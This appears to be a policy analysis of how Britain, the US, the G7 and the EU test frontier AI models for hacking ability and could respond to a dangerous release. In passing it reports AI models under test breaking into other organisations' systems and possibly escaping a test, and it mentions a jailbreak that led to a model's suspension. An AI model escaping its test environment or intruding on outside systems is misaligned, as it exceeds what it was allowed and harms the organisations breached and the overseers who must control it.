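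In Britain much of this work falls to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) projects the threat from AI-assisted attackers to 2028. In June GCHQ and its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

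The rise in attacks took months to appear. In late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). This was still true when the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November. Three weeks later, the agency announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

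Evidence from real attacks arrived only after some of them had happened. The NCSC attributed much of the rise to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Leaders who discussed only the newest model from OpenAI or Anthropic at a summit would miss most of this.

The last step is to turn a judgement into advice. On 1 December, AISI published its Zero Energy result and the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the message to organisations was to reassess their resilience now. This is probably the best working example of the whole path from test to public advice. Its weak point is that a headline such as "Solved Britain's hardest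 test" can easily leave out "with safeguards disabled, in a simulation". A prime minister who missed those words might demand the withdrawal of a model whose public version refuses such requests.

CAISI's path to the president has become less clear. ABC News reported that two former officials told the Associated Press the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president would bring it influence and money. Both could be true, and an ally reading an American assessment would have no easy way to tell whether anyone had edited it.

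### What security agencies want

Security agencies want early access to new models so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems before an enemy does. They also want to use the models themselves. According to the White House, the president's memorandum of 5 June directs them to adopt models quickly and from several suppliers.

The same memorandum requires departments to ensure that nobody, including the supplier, can disable or modify an AI system without prior approval if American forces depend on it. This is sensible for a commander in the middle of an operation, but if a developer discovered that a model was dangerous and wanted to withdraw it everywhere, the military's copies might have to keep running until officials agreed. The company might therefore be unable to complete a worldwide withdrawal on its own, even if leaders asked for one.

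The NSA and GCHQ's interest in secrecy is harder to reconcile with defence, because they break into foreign systems as well as protecting their own. A flaw that a model finds in common software is useful for both jobs. If an agency tells the software's maker, everyone gets the fix, including the agency's targets. If it keeps the flaw secret, hospitals and banks at home stay exposed. Secrecy used to be safer, because rivals might not find the flaw for years. Now that several companies' models can search for flaws, somebody else may well find the same one within weeks.

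The agencies also want to keep the best models from rivals, above all China, so they have a reason to give access to as few people as possible. But defending important software is a reason to give access to everyone who maintains it. The White House and Anthropic argued about this trade-off in the spring, over how many organisations should get Mythos.

### Why secrecy slows sharing

The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 makes these interests more important. Companies can decline to submit a model, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that nobody can opt out of the NSA's classified benchmarking.

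The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the order but acknowledges that adversaries who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. One expert at IAPS, an American think tank, welcomed the classified tests as part of a more systematic approach. But secrecy means that the public, many security professionals and perhaps even developers without a clearance will not learn the results. The order allows the government to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not mention allies.

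A classified finding can go only to people with the right clearance, over secure systems. The country that produced it normally has to agree before a recipient shares it further. To tell a wider group, officials write a version without the sensitive details and get it approved. These steps are manageable for a report on missile production, but they could take up most of the time available after a model announcement.

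The Five Eyes countries already have the clearances and systems to share intelligence, and are used to doing so, but only three of them (Britain, Canada and the United States) are in the G7. On an emergency G7 call, the British and Canadian prime ministers might have read an American assessment that the French, German, Italian and Japanese leaders had not. The G7's cybersecurity agencies have a working group that met in Paris on 27 May and aims to improve information sharing. Its declaration (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) covers general matters such as prioritising patches, but contains no arrangement for sharing tests of a particular model.

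CAISI's work could be easier to share, because it leads the government's unclassified evaluations. In June, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Republican senator Ted Budd's office, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible and work alongside the NSA. The ban cannot have been total, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared a month later. But all the assessments of individual 2026 models that NIST lists are of Chinese models, so foreign governments have to ask about American ones such as OpenAI's.

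### Should several countries test together?

Several governments could test a model at the same time and issue one assessment. If leaders trusted that assessment, they could spend a summit debating how to respond rather than what the model can do.

Leaders might currently start from different estimates of how far other models trail the frontier. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to be about eight months behind. AISI put the same model and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on hacking. The estimates are compatible because CAISI measured a wider range of abilities. But one minister could believe there were eight months to prepare and another that there were four, each citing a competent government institute.

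Joint testing would also spread the work. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told reporters in May that CAISI lacks the staff, computing power and specialised engineers of the big companies. Britain has more money for testing than CAISI but less certain access to American models, so working together could help both.

A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began in November 2024 under another name. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluating AI. It can help its members use the same methods, but it cannot make a company hand over a model.

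Companies would object mainly that a tester with deep access could learn their trade secrets, especially since some of the governments involved are trying to build their own AI industries. The June order provides for confidentiality and protection of developers' intellectual property, but only within the American scheme. Testers can reduce the risk by using the model on the developer's own servers, so that the weights never leave. The problem barely arose in the Kimi K3 test because neither government was protecting Moonshot's secrets. A better precedent is from 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested American models before release.

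Leaks are a more serious worry. Even if the weights stay with the developer, testers produce working attacks and lists of unrepaired flaws, and each additional institute is another place they could be stolen from. The incident AISI reported in August will not reassure doubters, although American companies had similar accidents that summer. A small group could hold the attack methods while a larger one received only the scores and test conditions. AISI's published results suggest that this can work, because they show how far a model got without explaining how to repeat what it did.

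The delay depends mostly on whether the institutes test the model one after another or at the same time. If Britain has to wait for a 30-day American review, as the September request implied, each additional country could add weeks, but institutes that start on the same day need not add any delay. The Kimi K3 assessment was finished a week after the model's release, though it covered only some aspects of hacking. Assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would probably take longer.

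If everyone runs the same test, such as The Last Ones, everyone will also miss whatever it doesn't measure. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that tests should be public and standard because the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves. Allies can easily repeat public tests, but developers can train their models to pass them. It seems best for institutes to share a public set of tests for comparison and for each to keep a private set that the others have not seen.

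The largest obstacle is that Washington has little need to agree. It can get the leading models first because, as the official who defended the September request put it, "they're American companies". Allies would have to offer something in return, such as testers, computing power or intelligence about who is attacking whom.

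## What can the G7 agree, and through which groups?

The governments most likely to ask the US about a new model already meet with it regularly in the G7. According to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish news report, members use the group mainly to coordinate policy and exchange views. The G7 has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent staff, and it doesn't vote. A joint statement needs every member's consent, so any one leader can block a sentence or the whole statement.

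Each leader appoints a personal envoy, called a sherpa, and the sherpas negotiate most of the summit text in the months beforehand. Finance, foreign and digital ministers meet separately in "tracks", with their own officials and declarations. If members can't agree on a text, or have no time to negotiate one, the chair can publish a statement in its own name. This statement describes the discussion but does not commit the other members.

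In a crisis, the sherpas might have a day or two instead of months to negotiate a text. Leaders could then most easily approve wording their ministers had already accepted, so what the G7 wrote in 2026 is a decent guide to what it could sign at short notice.

### An American chair from January

France holds the G7 presidency until the end of 2026. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), adopted in Paris on 29 May, welcomes the American presidency that follows in 2027. If OpenAI or Anthropic makes a major announcement that year, the Trump administration will decide whether the G7 meets and will control the first draft of any joint statement.

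It could help if the United States called the meeting. It would then presumably attend, and it would probably know more about the model than any other member. It also has more power over the company than the other six members combined.

If Washington again cut off foreign users, as it did in June, the other members would have to ask the US government to call a meeting about its own order. They could still talk among themselves, but they could not issue a G7 statement without American consent. Britain, as the next G20 chair, could raise the issue there, but the G20 includes China and Russia, so it would be poorly suited to discussing which allies should get an American model.

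### Four groups share the work

The G7 has no single working group for regulating AI. A footnote in the chair's statement of 20 October lists four existing channels, according to 春夏冬, whose account uses the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation.

| Group | Members | Main task | AI work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Officials from digital and technology ministries | Preparing the digital ministers' meetings | Comparing ways to assess AI risk; helping businesses adopt AI |
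| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres | Technical advice and information sharing | AI, alongside telecoms, small companies and new encryption |
| Cyber expert group | Cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities | Protecting the financial system from cyberattacks | Information sharing and best practice on frontier models |
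| Ise-Shima cyber group | Foreign ministry officials | Diplomacy about how states behave in cyberspace | No task by name in the leaders' June statement on growth |

The footnote lists members only for the cybersecurity and finance groups. The entries for the other two groups are based on the ministries they serve. Ise-Shima is the part of Japan where G7 leaders met in 2016 and agreed to set up the cyber group.

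The finance group had already published a statement on AI in October 2025, six months before Mythos. It encouraged authorities to monitor developments, work with companies and academics, and deal with new cybersecurity risks early, according to HM Treasury (2025). Finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October 2026. The next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an invented emergency. The G7 had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

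An exercise run by finance officials would test whether they can reach each other, but might not test whether Italy's central bank can get an answer from a US cybersecurity agency.

The June suspension would have been hard to assign to any one group. The jailbreak was a matter for cybersecurity agencies, the banks' loss of a defensive tool was one for the finance experts, and the quarrel among allies was one for diplomats. The order came from an export control bureau, which doesn't obviously belong to any of the four groups. None of these groups tests models, and the international network of testing institutes is outside the G7.

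The G7 also discusses AI in tracks that the footnote leaves out. The May declaration mentions contact groups on semiconductors and digital standards. France also hosted a summit of competition authorities on the resources that AI companies need, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These groups would have little to do in the first days of a crisis, but the same few officials in a small ministry may have to follow all of them.

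### The May declaration

The G7's digital ministers met seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, but their declaration doesn't mention the model. They recognised that AI systems can have design flaws and security weaknesses, and that people may misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks. Much of the declaration is about other subjects, such as helping small companies adopt AI, saving energy and protecting children online.

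G7 ministers' most useful promise for a future crisis was a modest one, to start discussions under the French presidency with members of the international testing network and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's research on AI. They wanted to make countries' ways of assessing AI risk easier to compare. If this worked, a British and a Japanese official could at least tell whether they disagreed about a model or had only measured it differently.

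### What leaders signed at Evian

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) contains the leaders' main instructions on AI, all in one paragraph. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, banks and technology companies. They asked the cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify best practices "as appropriate". They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, guests at the summit, also supported the statement.

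iTnews described this as giving officials the task of assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The text is weaker than that, since it asks ministers to discuss the subject and sets no deadline for a report.

The statement does not mention the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days earlier. Leaders called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and other commodities. An ally could quote that passage against a future order on AI, though Washington could easily reply that it concerns commodities.

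Raphaël Bitter of the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that follows the summits, is more positive. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that leaders unanimously agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI. That would be a much bigger commitment, but the phrase does not appear in the growth statement, and Bitter doesn't name a group that would do the sharing.

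The same research group checks whether members keep their promises. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, puts average compliance with past commitments on AI and quantum computing at 74 per cent, with the United States at 76 per cent. For the AI, quantum and digital commitments made at the 2025 summit in Canada, average compliance was 91 per cent and the United States scored 84 per cent. These respectable scores are evidence against the view that G7 statements are empty. However, a government can keep a promise to "further discuss" something just by holding a meeting, so the scores give little indication of whether it would share a sensitive test result or hold back a product.

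### The lunch with company heads

On the last day, the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Kirton counts this as only the second time G7 leaders had met business representatives in a formal summit session, after internet executives at Deauville in 2011. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, gives the session's title as "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption" and describes the companies as "quasi-diplomatic players".

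According to Constantin, two people told CNBC anonymously that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a US-led coalition that would shape international rules and standards for AI. One of the two sources said Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on controlled access to frontier models, a trade in chips and components that excluded China, and countering AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

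Sam Altman of OpenAI instead proposed an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. China could in principle join the forum, but it could hardly join a coalition designed to keep chips away from it. The forum would also be more useful to a leader who wants to know how dangerous a model is.

The obvious argument for American leadership is that a coalition without the United States would have few frontier models to share. An obvious objection is that Amodei was asking the US government to write the rules for everyone else when it had just taken his company's best models offline. Constantin adds that France and the EU have their own approach to regulation, which does not depend on American leadership.

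The guest list suggests that other members were hedging against dependence on the United States. The heads of Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Synthesia (Britain), Domyn (Italy) and Sakana AI (Japan) attended. Bitter takes this as a sign that members want their own AI industries because they see that dependence as a liability.

### The trusted partners scheme

The most practical idea at Evian was to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the restrictions. Representatives of several countries discussed it with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, over dinner on the first evening, according to diplomatic sources cited in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. The White House said only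 that it was in contact with its allies and was still addressing its security concerns about Anthropic's model.

Whether the partners are countries or companies affects who decides which organizations get a model. If Washington approved Japan as a country, Japanese authorities could decide which hospitals and power companies needed a model most. But American officials had just been arguing with Anthropic about a single South Korean telecommunications company, so they seem unlikely to approve everyone in a country at once. If Washington approved companies one by one, it would keep control, and the French government would have to lobby for French hospitals.

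A list of companies would also be easier to set up. Anthropic had already given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water. Officials could start with those organisations and remove any they distrusted.

President Macron said after the summit that he expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models, Bitter reports. After Lutnick withdrew the June order, allies could use Fable 5 again without an access scheme, which presumably reduced the pressure to finish one. No working scheme had been publicly announced by early December.

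American policy moved towards tighter control instead. In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). If CNBC's sources are right, Washington already has a way of selecting trusted partners, but there is no agreed way for allies to be included.

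### What the October statement added

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, with the OECD present. Five guest countries, including India and Brazil, joined only for a separate discussion about protecting young people online. The French chair issued a statement on AI security in its own name.

The language was stronger than in the May declaration and, unlike that declaration, mentioned unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The change probably reflects the incidents over the summer in which models under test broke into other companies' systems. Ministers also discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before a model goes on the market.

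The chair wrote that G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. An ally would want to quote this in a crisis, but it only describes a need and does not oblige anyone to report a jailbreak to others by a set deadline.

According to 春夏冬, the statement attributes to the French presidency, rather than to the members, the view that frontier models are "inherently global" in their risks and opportunities. Almost the same words appear in the Paris Call of 9 November, which the United States did not sign that day. This might be a coincidence of French drafting, but it would also fit with some members having declined to endorse the view.

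The chair preferred to use existing organisations. The statement points to the testing network, international standards bodies and the OECD's working party on AI governance. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had spoken to G7 counterparts about a new "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). There is no sign that the October meeting took up the idea of a board.

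### A high-level group for emergencies

The statement's most important passage for a future crisis describes a dedicated high-level group that would help the G7 tracks work together, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several of them at once. The members did not create this group. In the Japanese translation, they "were able to consider" it as one of several ways to improve coordination.

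There is a fairly strong case for a small group with one senior person from each G7 country. If a model like Mythos had appeared that week, central bankers, cybersecurity agencies, diplomats and digital ministries would have heard the news separately and called their own counterparts. The seven finance ministries might then have reached a different view from the seven cybersecurity agencies. The group could put these accounts together before leaders spoke.

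The simplest version of the high-level group may be the G7 sherpas plus one technical adviser each, ideally from the national testing institute. The sherpas already work across all the tracks, speak for their leaders and know each other well, so they could hold a call within hours. A separate fifth group might just add another meeting. But sherpas also have to deal with wars, sanctions and trade, and few of them can judge a test result, so they would need the advisers.

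Even a well-designed group would need to settle some practical questions. The statement, as 春夏冬 reports it, doesn't define a "serious" development, so members could disagree about whether to meet. It is also unclear who could convene the group, or whether members could show it classified results. Each government would have to choose a representative too. 春夏冬 makes this point about Japan, where the four existing channels run through different ministries, but it applies at least as much to the United States, where several departments disagreed about Anthropic all spring.

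The decision will soon pass to Washington. Kratsios has spoken against global governance of AI, but a call between seven allies and the EU would be much more limited and would not regulate any company. American officials also took part in the October meeting. The Trump administration could therefore accept the group without contradicting itself, particularly if it chaired the first session.

By early December nobody had publicly announced the group. The clearest next step on shared testing was the Paris Call, which came from outside the G7. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public collection. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, Canada and France were the only G7 countries to sign that day.

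The G7's foreign ministers were meeting in Paris at the same time, on 9 and 10 November, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026). The other members could have had someone there sign the call, so their absence from the first list was probably a choice. The call is still open to new signatures.

### Why the Hiroshima reports are not an alarm

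The G7 has one regular source of information from AI companies. The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its 2023 presidency, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers.

Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025. Thirty-one had answered a revised version by 2 October 2026, according to 春夏冬. Seven were Japanese both times, so the entire increase came from other countries. A wider "friends group" of supporting governments has 70 members, including the EU.

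These reports let officials compare what companies say about testing and security. A company that has described its safeguards in public may also find it awkward to abandon them. The shared questions give countries with no testing institute some idea of what to ask.

The questionnaire answers would be almost useless in an emergency. They describe a company's general practices, such as how it looks for risks and handles incidents, so nobody could learn from them that an incident had just happened. Companies also write the answers themselves and have a strong reason to leave out any weakness that attackers could use, because the answers are public.

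The reporting rounds are also too far apart to help with events like those in June. The two rounds came eighteen months apart, while about a day passed between Amazon's warning to officials and the shutdown. Even an honest report from Anthropic in the spring could not have mentioned the jailbreak, because Amazon had not yet found it.

An alarm needs a named person who can receive a confidential message at any hour, and a rule about which events companies must report. A questionnaire could at most record whether a company has such a contact. The quickest improvement for the G7 may be an agreement that Washington will pass on to the other members the warnings companies send to the SI Force.

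## What do Britain, the European Union, Canada and Japan want, and what can they do alone?

If the US government did not share its warnings, the other G7 members would have to rely on their own laws and testers. Only the European Union has a law written for models like Fable 5. Britain and Canada have no general AI law, though Britain has the best-known testing institute. Japan has one, but it sets no fines for companies that refuse to cooperate. All of them depend on American companies for the best models.

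Two public appeals from the autumn give a rough idea of what each government will ask for. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which national leaders began signing in September, asks for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and perhaps an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Paris Call of 9 November commits its signatories to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation.

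| Party | Who would speak on a leaders' call | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prime Minister Andy Burnham | no | no |
| European Commission | President Ursula von der Leyen | yes | no |
| France | President Emmanuel Macron | no | yes |
| Germany | Chancellor Friedrich Merz | yes | no |
| Canada | Prime Minister Mark Carney | yes | yes |
| Japan | The prime minister | no | no |

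The last two columns show the lists published on 21 September and 9 November. Both texts remain open for signature, so a missing name is weak evidence of opposition. Three weeks after the Paris Call, Burnham proposed something quite similar. The Prime Minister of Canada's list of signatories also includes companies from Britain, Germany and Japan (Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Sakana AI), but not their governments.

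### Britain's Manchester Compact

*Andy Burnham's AI Question* (Manthorpe) reported shortly before Burnham took office in July that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. But on 30 November he told a committee of MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year chairing the G20, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

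Events of the previous week had probably helped to change Burnham's mind. A cyberattack had forced some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline, and he said that the attackers had used AI tools. AISI's directors had also sent him a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. AISI believes, though it is "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

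ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary, summarises the letter's evidence. OpenAI reports that its average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day of their own, up from half a day in January. Anthropic reports that AI models lead 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. METR, an independent testing organisation, estimates from internal company data that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

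The first two figures are the companies' own, and six days of agent work could include a lot of wasted effort. METR's estimate is more worrying because it concerns results. If it is right, a government that takes a month to assess a model would end that month further behind the frontier than it would have a year ago.

Burnham wants other countries to agree on four "guardrails", which he hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

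- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would be the most useful in the week of a major announcement, because they would give leaders a prompt report and somebody independent to check it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first for much stronger models. In its letter, AISI reported "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for them. None of the four mentions keeping access to models, which British users lost overnight in June.

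Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait until November 2027. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also spoke by phone to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. Those calls are probably a better guide than the compact to what he would do in an emergency.

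His plan faces an obstacle in Washington. In September, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

AISI gives Britain some influence. After AISI tested Mythos in April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Burnham has now offered other countries AISI's expertise. The offer will be much help only while American companies keep giving AISI their models. In September, Burnham faced questions in Parliament about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

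### What ministers in London could order

Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee, which he will chair, to handle policy on the opportunities and risks of AI. In an emergency, the government would more likely use COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or another minister chairs it, and its membership changes with the crisis. For a dangerous model, the members might include the technology secretary, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre and a director of AISI.

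COBR, the British government's emergency committee, can meet within hours to collect reports and decide who does what. It has no legal powers, so ministers must use those Parliament has already given them. None of those powers clearly lets a minister make OpenAI or Anthropic withdraw a model.

The governing Labour Party promised such powers in its 2024 manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Parliament has not passed such regulation. When an MP asked about this, a minister replied that existing rules apply to AI "at the point of use", and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers regulate more chatbots, according to the parliamentary record in Westminster Brief. A hospital that uses a model must therefore follow the rules for hospitals.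 This approach works reasonably well when a chatbot gives patients bad advice, but it doesn't restrict a model that helps a stranger break into the hospital's computers.

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The organisations under attack would have to report, so these provisions would not require a developer to tell anyone if it discovered a dangerous ability in its own model.

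Britain's strongest emergency power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make temporary regulations, with the force of an Act of Parliament, when an emergency is happening or about to happen. The act defines an emergency as something that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Human welfare includes supplies of money, food, water and energy, communications, and health services. The regulations must be urgent and necessary, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

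A successful attack on the payment system would easily qualify. Ministers might then be able to order British internet providers to block a service, or tell companies to disconnect vulnerable machines. An announcement that a model *could* attack the payment system is a much harder case, because no damage has occurred and it may not be imminent. The regulations also apply only within the United Kingdom, so ministers could not use them to switch off a server in Virginia. British governments have been very reluctant to use this power, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they relied on public health law and a new act instead.

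The government would therefore depend heavily on persuasion and advice. On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that people open a second bank account in case of an attack (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). That is sensible advice, and a government can give it without a new law.

### How the EU could take a model off its market

The European Commission wants companies to follow one set of rules across the EU's 27 countries, and the AI Act gives it the power to enforce them. The act calls systems such as Fable 5 "general-purpose AI models" and places extra duties on the most capable ones, which it describes as having "systemic risk". The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers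 apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

This year's amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, left intact the Commission's powers to question developers, test models and seek their withdrawal. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 and 93, which grant those powers. The amendments did postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

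Suppose independent experts suspect that a new model could help attackers shut down power grids. The full procedure would go like this:

1. **Alert.** The act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
2. **Information.** The Commission can demand the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. European Commission's *Article 91* requires it to set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The panel can also ask it to send such a request.
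3. **Evaluation.** After consulting a board of member states' representatives, the AI Office can test the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. Under European Commission's *Article 92*, it can ask for access through an API (the interface that other software uses to reach a model) or for the source code.
4. **Measures.** If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

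The AI Office can start without an alert, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before each of the last three steps. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for risk reduction, but not before it asks for a withdrawal. On a plain reading, officials could therefore ask for a withdrawal within days if it were "necessary and appropriate", though the company would surely contest this. Article 94 also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules, which normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond before a decision. Authorities can skip this wait in urgent cases.

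The Commission cannot itself switch off a model. If a company refuses its request, the main penalty is a fine of up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. The request would cover only the EU market, whereas Lutnick's letter of 12 June led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide.

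In a crisis, a milder provision might be the most useful. If a company offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the company's promises legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations this way. A developer might offer to limit a model to vetted European defenders until its safeguards improved. Such an agreement would resemble the deal Anthropic reached with Lutnick in June, but with a clear legal basis.

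### Has Brussels used any of these powers?

The Commission has used its power to demand information from AI developers. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

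The Commission's language then became tougher. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Regnier also mentioned restricting, withdrawing or recalling models "in extreme cases", a possibility the Commission had not previously raised in public about specific incidents.

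By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that it had forced a company to undergo an evaluation, fined one, or asked one to withdraw a model.

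Lawyers dispute whether the act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asks whether this exemption includes a model that escapes from a test. The Commission's best reply is probably that some duties begin before release. Developers must, for instance, notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But if the next major announcement concerned a model that a company was still testing in California, the Commission's strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, might be useless because nobody in Europe could buy the model yet.

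Speed is another problem. The incidents happened in July, and officials were still gathering information three months later. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when talks fall short. Before those powers took effect, Christoph wrote that the unit overseeing the most capable models was small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even smaller. He cited a recommendation for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission is therefore likely to investigate carefully, but unlikely to reach a decision within three days.

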